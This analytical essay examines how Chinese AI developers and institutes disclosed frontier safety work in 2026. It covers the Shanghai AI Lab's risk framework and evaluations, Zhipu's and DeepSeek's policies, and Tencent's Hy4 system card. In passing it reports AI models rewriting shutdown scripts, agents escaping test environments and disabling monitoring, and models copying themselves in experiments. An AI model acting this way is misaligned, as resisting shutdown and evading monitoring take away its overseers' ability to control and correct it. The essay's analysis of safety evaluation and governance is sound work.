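| Self-replication | Copying itself onto other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

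No model crossed a red line, but this is only partly reassuring because the laboratory did not test some of the strongest models of the time. For instance, it tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the more capable Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also available. The laboratory also found that newer models were gradually getting lower safety scores on cyberattack, persuasion and collusion, whereas on a 45-degree graph safety should rise with capability.

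The report still contains far more about frontier risk than any of the four Chinese companies had published by then. It made public how a Chinese state-backed institute had tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models for self-replication and deception.

### The second evaluation

The laboratory updated the report in February 2026. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers five areas: cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. For AI research, the laboratory studied agents that may change for the worse as they add to their own memory and tools.

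It left out biology and chemistry, the area with the least certain result in 2025, even though the laboratory had said that area needed closer examination. Concordia AI's separate monitoring platform covers those risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

This time the laboratory chose 13 models, eight of them Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and two Qwen models but none from DeepSeek. AI45Lab's online summary, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, gives the scores of ten of the 13 models on PACEbench, in which an AI agent attacks simulated networks with real software flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 0.190, slightly more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 0.161. GLM-4.7 scored 0.166 and Kimi K2 only 0.063.

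The summary is inconsistent about the hardest part of the test, in which the targets have active defences. According to the text, every model failed to get past them, but the table lists a score of 0.333 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.1. The caption attributes such successes to reasoning models, although AI45Lab classifies MiniMax-M2.1 as a standard model. If the table is right, an open-weight Chinese model got past defences that stopped Gemini 3 Pro, which a regulator would want to know.

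The persuasion results are more dramatic, with the models changing opinions in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations. However, AI45Lab counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, so a very slight shift counted the same as changing sides.

AI45Lab also describes ways to reduce the risks. In one method, an AI agent attacks a computer system while another repairs it. After five rounds, the stronger models were stopping about 90% of attacks. A company could use this method without publishing anything about its own models.

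The summary does not sort the models into zones, so the second evaluation is less useful to a developer than the first. Alibaba could not decide from a PACEbench score of 0.190 alone whether to restrict a model. The figures also soon became outdated. By August 2026, Zhipu considered GLM-5.3's hacking skills strong enough to delay the release of its weights.

### How it compares with Meta's framework

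Like the Shanghai framework, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* derives its thresholds from the outcomes it is meant to prevent in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control. Both frameworks leave decisions to people inside the developer, who in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework sit on risk committees and review boards.

The main difference is that Meta wrote its framework for its own models, while the Shanghai framework is a guide for developers in general. Meta therefore had to account for Muse Spark when the model reached one of the company's thresholds. The Shanghai laboratory did not include any of its own models in either evaluation, so neither shows how it would treat a worrying result that affected its own plans.

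As written, the Shanghai framework is stricter about stopping than the policies of Meta and three other leading American companies. Under the framework, a developer must suspend a red-zone model. By July 2026, the four American companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. But the laboratory had little to lose by writing a strict rule, because the companies that would have to suspend their models had not agreed to follow it.

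Outsiders have slightly more power to check Meta. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the state could take Meta to court for ignoring its own. Proving what had happened inside the company would still be difficult, and American developers can change their frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, says it expects its *Frontier Safety Framework* to "evolve substantially". No court could hold Alibaba to the Shanghai thresholds, since Alibaba never accepted them.

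METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reflects this difference. It lists twelve developers with published policies, including companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China. The list includes a Google DeepMind document from September 2025, so METR compiled it after the Shanghai framework appeared.

### What the exception disproves

The framework is a counterexample to the claim that no Chinese institution can publish such work. The laboratory wrote about deception, self-replication and models escaping control, named Chinese companies' models in its results, and published the evaluation in English. Huo's praise suggests that at least some officials welcomed it.

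Official tolerance seems to have lasted. In July 2026 the state broadcaster favourably covered a Shanghai forum on frontier AI and agents, where experts released five pieces of work on AI safety (Wang and Gao, 2026, *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*). The companies therefore had a model and good reason to think they could safely copy it.

Those companies still had more to lose than the laboratory did, because they would be reporting on their own products. The laboratory's experience is little evidence of how officials would react to such reports. It also fits the idea that frontier safety work in China comes mainly from the few places that employ safety researchers.

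### Zhipu and DeepSeek in late 2026

A Tsinghua University web page lists the 2025 evaluation under the names of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as "Adopted by international AI safety institutions", but does not name any. Zhipu is the clearest case of a developer using the framework. In November 2026, sixteen months after the original framework appeared, three Zhipu employees and five people from Concordia AI published the adaptation for open-weight models.

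Tse and colleagues take their red and yellow lines from version 2.0. They change what developers should do in the yellow zone, because a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer check users' identities or filter their requests. They recommend that a developer considering open weights instead release the model in stages, give access only to approved users, or offer it through its own service while deciding whether to release the weights. The developer should also judge the model by what a well-funded team could make it do with further training. An open-weight model may therefore reach a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

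The adaptation gives the argument from distance a more respectable form. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below the closed frontier, reasoning that these add little to existing danger. They recommend standardised evaluations for models level with the frontier, and the most intensive testing and outside audits for any that surpass it. A Chinese lab eight months behind could cite this to justify doing less, but would find it harder to justify doing nothing or to keep using the argument as the gap closed.

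The adaptation is weaker on loss of control. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. But in Concordia AI's own assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published the same month, the model rewrote shutdown scripts much more often without guardrails, and people who run downloaded weights can omit them. This is one result from an artificial test, but it suggests a plausible way open release could increase the risk.

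The document is also a set of recommendations to developers, not Zhipu's own safety policy, and it contains no promise about the next GLM model. It cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example without saying which zone the model was in. Developers are supposed to set thresholds through "a holistic judgment" of the environment, the threat, the capability and society's ability to withstand harm. This may be sensible, but an outsider would find it very hard to show that Zhipu had crossed a threshold.

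DeepSeek made a stronger commitment on 3 December 2026, when it published an internal policy on its website. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the policy sorts the company's unreleased models into three risk tiers, L1 to L3, and sets out how DeepSeek assesses risks, reduces them and approves releases. Unlike the Shanghai framework, it applies to a particular company's models before the public can download them. Until then, DeepSeek had no published policy of this kind while observers were trying to explain its silence.

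DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. These closely match the risks for which version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework has red lines, but that does not prove DeepSeek adopted the framework. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models lists almost the same four risks and, like DeepSeek, calls them systemic risks, so the company may have been thinking of European regulators. Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework, had also assessed V4 Pro for these risks a few weeks earlier, and DeepSeek paid for the assessment.

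## Chinese-language discussion and the small existential-risk community

Concordia AI, a small Beijing organisation, helped write the Shanghai laboratory's framework, adapted it for open-weight models with Zhipu, and assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The resulting documents are among the most detailed Chinese ones on frontier risk. So few people in China may work on the subject that nobody presses the labs to discuss it. Alternatively, there may be plenty of discussion in Chinese, with foreigners noticing only the part that reaches them in English.

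### Where the discussion takes place

Much Chinese writing on AI appears on WeChat, where companies, institutes and individual authors run accounts that somewhat resemble newsletters. Foreign search engines cover these posts poorly, so outsiders usually need to know which accounts to read.

Conference talks are just as easy to miss. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, leaders at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 spoke across the street from the crowded exhibition hall, in careful language that companies would interpret as policy guidance. Smaller sessions on governing agents discussed safety questions only distantly related to superintelligence, including whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity cards.

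Party journals and newspapers carry more authority, and *Qiushi*'s November 2026 article on an "intelligence explosion" mattered mainly because it appeared in a Party journal. Scientists and lawyers also write at greater length in academic journals.

Chinese readers can follow the Western debate too. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a study of more than 60 mainland media pieces about four recent Western essays, which found that the pieces generally treated the essays' warnings as urgent and credible. In April, after US senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, several Chinese sites carried a commentary on it. The commentary stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

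*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, draws mostly on Chinese-language sources. Many are speeches that the scientists gave to Chinese audiences and nobody promoted abroad, which is a good reason to doubt some foreigners' suspicion that Chinese scientists talk about safety mainly to reassure the West. According to the essay, however, experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, though they have considerable freedom while the leadership has no settled view.

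### Other names for self-improvement

The researcher Zilan Qian argues that Chinese researchers discuss recursive self-improvement but use other terms for it. If so, a foreigner who searches for a literal translation of the English phrase will miss some of the discussion and may conclude that nobody in China has thought about it.

Several Chinese documents support Qian's argument. Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AI improving itself "self-iteration" in 2025, and TC260, the standards committee, wrote of "self-acceleration" in 2026. Zhipu wants a "fully self-training" model. The idea appeared in China as early as 2015, when an article by the computer scientist Huang Tiejun gave machines' potential to improve themselves as one reason they might surpass the human brain.

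By the autumn of 2026 the difference in vocabulary mattered less. Zhipu's Tang Jie was using the English abbreviation RSI, and Tencent's chief AI scientist called RSI "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. Qian's point therefore helps more with finding older texts than with explaining why labs still say little about the dangers. For example, searching for "self-iteration" turns up Wu's speech but no plan for control.

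### What 102 texts contain

SemiAnalysis, which counted safety results for 857 models in an October 2026 study, also reviewed 102 texts by Chinese authors. Frontier risk or loss of control appeared in 86% of the texts by technical scientists, but in 22% of those by legal scholars and 23% of those by officials. Of 42 technical authors, 22 would make further development conditional on safety.

These are high figures for the scientists. If each of the 42 wrote one text, about 36 of them raised the danger, and just over half of the 42 asked for a condition that no leading Chinese developer had by then accepted in a published policy. On that assumption, at least 14 raised the danger without asking for the condition.

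However, the 86% figure comes from a review of published texts, and it probably overstates how many Chinese scientists are worried, because those who think AI will never escape human control have less reason to write about it. The lower figures for lawyers and officials may matter more to the labs, because lawyers and officials draft and enforce the rules. A developer could often hear warnings from professors and still not expect a regulator to ask about loss of control.

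SemiAnalysis also found that the founders or chief executives of five of the nine companies it studied take no public part in the discussion. This seriously weakens the explanation that Chinese labs only seem silent because foreigners don't read Chinese, since these executives don't discuss the subject publicly in Chinese either.

The language barrier explains what foreigners miss about China in general better than it explains the labs' silence. Anyone who relies on English sources will underestimate how many Chinese scientists discuss loss of control. But company policies and test results were largely missing in Chinese as well as in English up to the summer of 2026.

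In one case, the English text goes slightly further than the Chinese. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that later revised the industry commitments, issued a statement in Paris in February 2025, and Singer and colleagues reproduce both versions. The English version calls for countries to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that might threaten humanity. The Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems (进行预警) but does not mention thresholds.

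### What the scientists argue

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit research institute that was among the first in China to build large language models. In 2021 he and six co-authors published one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the risks of artificial general intelligence. They attributed these risks to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "consciousness" that people cannot control.

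*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes this list as similar to Western ones but the argument as often confused. In one place the paper treats "consciousness" as a useful ability to learn, and in another as a source of danger. It proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then says that recreating those values would be extremely difficult without copying a whole human brain. The essay suggests that such ideas have probably rarely faced hard criticism from others who care about the same problem. That seems a fair guess, and it would be one drawback of a small community.

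Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models. By 2025 he was arguing that people should build stronger defenses rather than make AI less capable. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and the Beijing academy has produced little safety research to support either.

Zhang Bo, a founder of China's AI field, uses "control" in a different sense. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control" while the machines were still rudimentary. Zhang meant that neural networks are unreliable and hard to direct. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has some commercial interest in the problem.

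A text like Zhang's could count towards a high figure for "loss of control" without being about superintelligence. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, was much more explicit at the 2024 World AI Conference. He compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

### The people and organisations

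Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about existential risk. He has unusual standing in China. Xi Jinping wrote him a public letter of praise, and some of the country's leading AI start-ups draw people from the undergraduate class he founded at Tsinghua University. Xue Lan, who runs a governance institute at Tsinghua, advises the State Council.

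Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the United Nations Security Council about possible human extinction and directs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai laboratory that published the risk framework. A group at Fudan University has studied the narrower question of whether models can copy themselves. In December 2024 it reported that a Meta model had done so in half of its trials and an Alibaba model in 90%, after the researchers gave the models tools and told them to replicate.

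Concordia AI connects many of these people. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, its founder, Brian Tse, describes it as a social enterprise. It publishes a newsletter, monitors models, and holds meetings on safety in China. One of its staff also helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Britain commissioned after its 2023 summit.

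The community was still growing in the summer of 2026. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing a couple of days before that year's World AI Conference and found Chinese and Western research strikingly similar.

The China AI Safety and Development Association looks like the most official of these bodies, but it may be the least able to put pressure on a company. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Chinese scientists saw Britain and the United States announce the first government AI safety institutes. Several Chinese groups then competed to become the national counterpart. The association was set up as a network that included many of them, so the government did not have to choose one.

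Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the association's main job was to represent China abroad. It seemed to have no dedicated staff, research team or budget, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The association's members can test models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory does, but the association had no apparent power to demand a test from DeepSeek or delay a release by Alibaba.

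Even its name suggests caution at home. "Safety" comes before "development" in English, while the order is reversed in Chinese.

### How these ideas reached American labs

American developers heard about superintelligence from their own founders, funders and employees. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence before co-founding DeepMind in 2010. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company with safety as its stated purpose.

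Zhipu comes closest to this among the four Chinese developers, because its chief executive signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin started companies to pursue very capable AI, but neither has cited fear of losing control of it as a reason.

Concern about existential risk also reached Western labs through their funders. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long supported work on existential risk, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. None of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's backers is known to have asked for a frontier safety framework in return for funding. Foreign foundations would also have trouble playing this role in China, because a law in force since 2017 requires them to have a registered office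 or a Chinese partner to operate there.

Americans also had forums where amateurs and professionals argued about superintelligence safety for years before AI models were very capable. LessWrong was the best known, and some of its readers later worked at the labs. China has conferences, private chat groups and WeChat accounts, but no public forum that has influenced its developers as much. The conferences bring scientists and companies together for only a few days, and officials often shape the discussion. A young engineer is less likely to spend years defending an unpopular argument about superintelligence in these settings than on a public forum.

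Staff who change jobs may be the most important channel. Jan Leike worked on keeping advanced AI under human control at DeepMind, then OpenAI, then Anthropic. The testing organisation METR grew out of a group whose founder had led similar research at OpenAI. Leike has no obvious Chinese counterpart. Yao's former students move into start-ups, but there is little sign that they do so to work on the risks he warns about. Liu Shengyu, an infrastructure engineer at DeepSeek, wrote about superhuman AI in September 2026 but was mainly worried about who would own it.

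Concordia AI has partly made up for these missing channels by working with DeepSeek and Zhipu from outside, which gives it access but no authority. A consultant can report that a model rewrites its shutdown script, but has no role in release decisions, where some employees could argue for delaying the model.

### Does the size of the community explain the silence?

Chinese publications fit this explanation quite well. Detailed work on frontier risk came first from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and university groups. Zhipu, the company with the closest university ties, spoke about the subject earlier than its rivals. Even DeepSeek relied on Concordia AI to test its model for loss of control.

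China's frontier safety field may be small partly because the companies created little demand for it. If DeepSeek or Alibaba had advertised well-paid jobs in frontier safety in 2023, which Alibaba at least could have afforded to do, more Chinese graduates would probably have trained for them.

Meta also complicates this explanation. It had few of the personal ties to the existential-risk community that shaped OpenAI and Anthropic, and its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, openly mocked fears of an AI takeover. Meta still published a framework as legal deadlines approached, which suggests that a government can make a company publish without first persuading its staff that the risk is real.

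Yao, Zeng and Concordia AI had been warning about extreme risks for years before the companies began to disclose more in the autumn of 2026, so something else must have contributed to the timing. Their work probably affected what DeepSeek published, since the company needed someone competent to test its model, but it does less to explain why DeepSeek wanted the test that autumn rather than a year earlier.

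The association of AI safety with foreign AI leaders may have made the community's job harder. Lee reports that when American AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, Chinese state media described the idea as a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese scientist who proposed a slowdown that month risked appearing to speak for Anthropic. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that AI safety has to become a domestic priority and cannot succeed as a foreign demand. It draws a parallel with climate change, which Chinese policymakers came to treat as a serious danger in its own right after a turning point in the late 2000s.

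### Zhu Songchun and the cultural explanation

Some Chinese scientists think the danger is exaggerated. Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, expressed scepticism at the 2026 World AI Conference. He has long compared systems trained on huge amounts of data to parrots, which repeat what they hear, and real intelligence to a crow that works out how to solve a new problem. If he is right, making language models larger would not by itself lead to superintelligence.

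Zhu could be wrong about the risk even if he is right about understanding. An agent can break out of a test environment or disable its monitoring without understanding anything in Zhu's sense, and some agents had already done both by that autumn. But because Zhu is a leading scientist, a Chinese executive who wants to dismiss the subject can cite him, much as American executives could cite LeCun.

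In September 2026, Lily Kuo offered a broader explanation in a *New York Times* article, which *The Straits Times* in Singapore reprinted as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Kuo contrasts Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable AI with a simple response available in Beijing, which is to pull the plug, cut off the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. An AI-generated summary above the reprint adds that Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature, while Westerners tend to imagine an apocalypse.

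Some evidence suggests that public attitudes differ. In a 47-country KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. In the 2015 article, Huang also looked forward to humanity merging into the evolution of a "superbrain", which sounds rather like the cultural account.

The survey did not ask about superintelligence, though, and people can expect large benefits from a technology they also consider dangerous. Chinese respondents may have been thinking of growth, convenience or national success. Huang's hope is also not especially Chinese, since some American technologists have long wanted people to merge with machines.

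The SemiAnalysis figures are stronger evidence against the cultural explanation. Frontier risk or loss of control came up in 86% of texts by Chinese technical scientists but only 22% of those by Chinese legal scholars, even though the two groups share a culture. Profession seems to matter much more than inherited ideas about nature.

Official language has also changed too fast for culture to be the main cause. In July 2026, Xi said that as AI advances, safeguards against loss of control must improve faster too. Some foreigners suspect that "loss of control" means the Party's loss of control over society. The host of The Cognitive Revolution calls that reading incomplete rather than wrong, and points out that Xi showed more concern for safety in his speech than prominent American politicians were showing.

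Kuo's point about pulling the plug is stronger, because Beijing can quickly shut down a company or a data centre. But it could not switch off copies of an open-weight model that people abroad had already downloaded.

### General AI without superintelligence

After DeepSeek and Zhipu made general AI their stated goal, it became hard to claim that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and labs did not really believe in artificial general intelligence. Outsiders used to say this, and Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts insisted on it for a long time.

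A newer, narrower claim comes from jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese companies now expect general AI but not superintelligence, and suspects that this affects how they think about risk. That would help explain their silence. A developer who expects AI to become excellent at engineering would worry about hacking, job losses and faulty code, but would have less reason to plan for a system that could outwit everyone supervising it.

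The claim fits the precautions that companies took in autumn 2026, since Moonshot and Alibaba both addressed cyberattacks first. It fits less well with what executives say. Wu made superintelligence Alibaba's goal in 2025, and Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed a call to prohibit it, which he is unlikely to have done if he thought it impossible. Wu may have been using the word loosely, though, as a grander name for very useful AI.

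## Tencent's 2026 system card

Tencent, the Shenzhen company behind the messaging service WeChat, launched its flagship model Hy4 on 4 November 2026 and promised to publish a system card. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports that the card came out with the model's weights on 20 November, and calls it a "safety evaluation card". This was a sharp change for Tencent, as SemiAnalysis had found a published safety result for only one of the company's 133 releases up to mid-September.

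One card barely changes that record. Even if Hy4 and the smaller Hy4 flash both counted as releases with results, Tencent would have results for only 3 of 135 releases, or about 2%. But Tencent promised results on cyberattack and biology, which SemiAnalysis had found in only three documents from all nine companies.

### Hacking lessons left out of the training data

During training, Tencent limited Hy4's hacking skills by filtering out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Reverse engineering means working out how a finished program functions without its source code. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points. Both are ordinary jobs in computer security, so the filter probably also kept Hy4 from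 learning some legitimate skills.

Tencent kept the defensive material, as Alibaba later did with Qwen4-Max. Tencent says it prioritized proof-of-concept work, which uses a small demonstration to show that a software flaw is real. Attackers can often build an exploit from such a demonstration.

Tencent's own safety specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign of an elevated risk that people would use it to break into software or get around its protections, according to *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. They also concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments much easier.

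Hy4 seems to have had less protection against biological misuse than against hacking. Chang's *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026) reports that Tencent limited cybersecurity data to reduce the risk of both cyberattacks and harmful biological research. But limiting that data would do very little to reduce a model's knowledge of pathogens. According to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026), Tencent also said that Hy4's biological abilities were far below high-risk thresholds because the model could not yet turn basic knowledge into protocols that someone could follow.

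That reason may not last, because Tencent is trying to build the missing skill. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, plans an "autonomous science lab" that can run complex experiments from start to finish, which requires producing workable protocols. He expects AI's cyber and biological capabilities to "reach a threshold where they can actually cause harm."

Hy4's licence also lets users modify the model, and TechNode reports that Tencent supplied resources for fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. As with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a well-funded group could therefore teach the model what its developer left out, although most amateurs lack the equipment to retrain a model with 770 billion parameters. Tencent's results would be much more reassuring if they also held for a version that skilled people had retrained to carry out attacks.

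### Compared with Meta's report on Muse Spark

To interpret a claim like Tencent's, outsiders need a published framework that defines the developer's risk levels. Meta had already published one when it released its document for the Muse Spark model, so readers could look up what Meta meant by rating the model "high risk" for chemical and biological harm before safeguards.

Tencent also compared its model, Hy4, with a high-risk threshold. Readers can't judge the comparison without knowing who set the threshold and what Hy4 would have to do to cross it. Tencent is not on METR's list of developers with published safety policies. Meta also reported the risk without safeguards, which is the most important figure for a downloadable model, and the result was unfavorable. All the results Tencent announced at launch were reassuring.

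The card's timing was better than that of most Chinese safety results. Tencent published it on the day it released Hy4's weights, a release it could not reverse. People had been able to use Hy4 through Tencent's cloud service since 4 November, 16 days earlier, but Tencent could still have changed or withdrawn that service. Still, readers who found a serious problem in the card had no chance to object before the weights were public.

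### Loss of control and self-improvement

Tencent said its safety work on Hy4 focused on cybersecurity and biology, and it promised a system card with evaluations in those two areas. Neither description includes loss of control. Reuters nonetheless presented the restrictions on hacking as part of an effort by Chinese and American companies to prevent loss of control. Reuters is partly right, because an agent that is bad at hacking will find it harder to break out of a test environment the way OpenAI's agents did in July. But the restrictions do not stop an agent from misusing access it already has.

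In October, Tencent disclosed that agents connected with Tencent Cloud had behaved unexpectedly while browsing the web and searched for information on Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba. Tencent was using the agents to test other companies' models and, according to InternetUA, stressed that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible. An internal review found no evidence that the agents had chosen targets deliberately or coordinated with each other. Tencent promised to monitor and control agents' internet access more closely.

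The incident was minor, but Tencent is giving its models more to do. In August, Tencent said a preview version of Hy4 had helped develop itself by proposing training methods, running experiments and using the results in the next round. The company called this an "early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". The preview also raised the throughput of the system that runs it by 31.8%.

By November, Tencent was using Hy4 to improve the training of other models. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模* (2026) reports that Hy4, working with a research agent called Hyra 2.0, made the training system for smaller models of the same design 20.1% faster. Tencent said Hy4 was entering the "next stage" of recursive self-improvement. Removing hacking data does not address the danger that one model will pass a mistake on to the next, which is also present in Zhipu's plans. A system card covers one finished model,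 so Tencent would need a frontier safety framework to commit to rules for the models Hy4 helps build.

### What changed in 2026

Tencent released the Hy4 preview in August. None of the limitations it listed in the model's card, *Hy4 Preview*, concerned safety. Three months later, in November, Tencent was publishing safety evaluations. Chinese culture and language hadn't changed in between, so they can't by themselves explain both why Tencent was silent and why it stopped being silent.

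The same argument counts against the pre-launch review, which had used the same national standard since November 2025. Causes that stay constant can still matter, because a company that dislikes publicity may need a stronger push before it publishes. They may also help explain what is still missing, such as plans for controlling superintelligence. But something else must have changed, and there are several candidates:

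- Chinese models became more dangerous. In August, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on a test of hacking ability.
- American developers had serious accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face in July gave companies everywhere an example of agents leaving a test environment.
- Chinese officials paid more attention to extreme risks. The industry ministry's safety benchmark, which Chen described in July, addressed concerns such as data leaks and invented answers. By October Li Chijiang, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, was telling the United Nations that AI was "lowering the barrier to entry for terrorist attacks".
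- Foreigners looked more closely at Chinese models. China Economic Review relayed SemiAnalysis's count in October, the same month that Cohere made its accusation about a Qwen model. Tencent also sells Hy4 through OpenRouter, an international marketplace for AI models, where buyers can easily choose a competitor.

Hy4's training schedule helps to separate these causes. Tencent filtered the data during training, and 智东西 reports that the company greatly expanded both pre-training and post-training after the August preview. Tencent therefore probably decided on the filter well before 24 October, when Moonshot announced its own cut in hacking skills, and perhaps before SemiAnalysis's study appeared. The announcement and the study could still have affected whether Tencent wrote a card and how prominently it announced the precautions. The July break-in and Zhipu's August warning came early enough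 to affect the training too. This is an inference from dates, and Tencent could have changed the last stage of training within weeks.

Official pressure is harder to date. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts were warning that a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese models closed the gap with the frontier. A company that expected new rules had a reason to show that it could release weights responsibly before the government decided whether to restrict them. BigGo Finance also points to growing pressure on open-weight developers to prove that their approach is safe, while Anthropic and others argue that the most advanced models should stay closed. Yao replies that open models can strengthen defences too. A published safety evaluation makes that argument easier to defend in Beijing and abroad.

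Yao may be part of the explanation. He worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent, so he had seen an American lab's safety practices firsthand, and he said publicly that "all Chinese companies" must take these issues very seriously. Few other Chinese developers have a chief scientist with that background. But his presence at Tencent can't explain the steps that Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek took in the same season.

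Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba also continued to speak as a group. They helped draft a frontier AI safety report for the World Internet Conference, which BigGo Finance, in an article of 9 November, dated to the previous week. The drafters warned that AI's growing ability to design pathogens was "potentially creating major public health risks."

### Are Chinese models too far behind to be dangerous?

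Huawei chairman Eric Xu doubted whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American developers debate. This is the simplest version of the argument that Chinese labs say little about superintelligence safety because they are still far from building it. If that explains their silence, disclosure should increase as their models become more capable.

Capability here can mean either what a model is able to do or how close it is to the best model in the world. A Chinese model may become much better at hacking and still fall further behind if American models improve even faster.

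Under the first meaning, the explanation has some support. Chinese developers took their most specific precautions against cyberattacks, an area where their models were improving quickly. Zhipu and Moonshot acted after measuring their own models' hacking skills. Tencent restricted training data on hacking and reported that Hy4's weaker biological skills were still well below the danger level. This roughly fits the idea that companies respond to a danger when they see it in their own models.

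But Tencent's August release is hard to explain if disclosure simply follows capability. The company called the preview's improvement "the largest generation-over-generation gain we've measured" and said it put the model at the open-source frontier, yet the release came without a substantial safety evaluation.

Tencent published its system card when its model, Hy4, was by its own account some way behind the frontier. In its November launch post, Tencent said Hy4 was still far behind the top closed models, especially on Tencent's own hardest tests of mathematics, long software projects, model development and visual questions, according to 智东西. Yao, however, said the gap between Chinese and American models was not large. Hy4 ranked second among Chinese models on Artificial Analysis at launch, but by early December no Chinese model was in the world's top ten. DeepSeek was in a similar position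 when it published the risk policy that Yicai Global reported in December.

Tencent's results also fit poorly with the explanation that companies stay quiet because they have nothing dangerous to report, since Tencent announced that Hy4 posed no elevated risk. Companies may find it easier to publish good results, in which case disclosure could fall as models become more capable. But Zhipu's warning about GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's commissioned assessment suggest that at least some Chinese companies will publish worrying results. Tencent will face a harder test if a later model can write workable biological protocols, because it would then have to report the danger, hold back the weights, or explain why it did neither.

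In suggesting that Chinese companies speed up to "feel the risks", Xu overlooks risks they had already felt, such as misbehaviour by DeepSeek's and Tencent's own agents. Huawei itself joined the drafters who warned about pathogen design in November. Waiting to feel a risk is also a poor plan for a developer that releases its model weights publicly.

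## How American race arguments use the silence

Some Americans see the Chinese labs' silence as a reason for the United States to keep developing AI as fast as it can. Their conclusion is the race argument, which holds that the United States cannot slow AI development because China will not. The silence can support it through a chain of inferences:

- Chinese labs publish nothing on superintelligence safety.
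- They therefore do no work on it.
- China therefore will not slow down.
- The United States therefore cannot slow down.

In September 2026 Thompson said he often hears the later steps of this argument in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. He had also heard many people around the AI industry admit they were not China experts and then defend American strategy with claims about China.

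Prominent Americans mostly use the later steps. On 14 September, President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it is "all over" if America loses AI to China. Neither claim depends on what Chinese labs publish.

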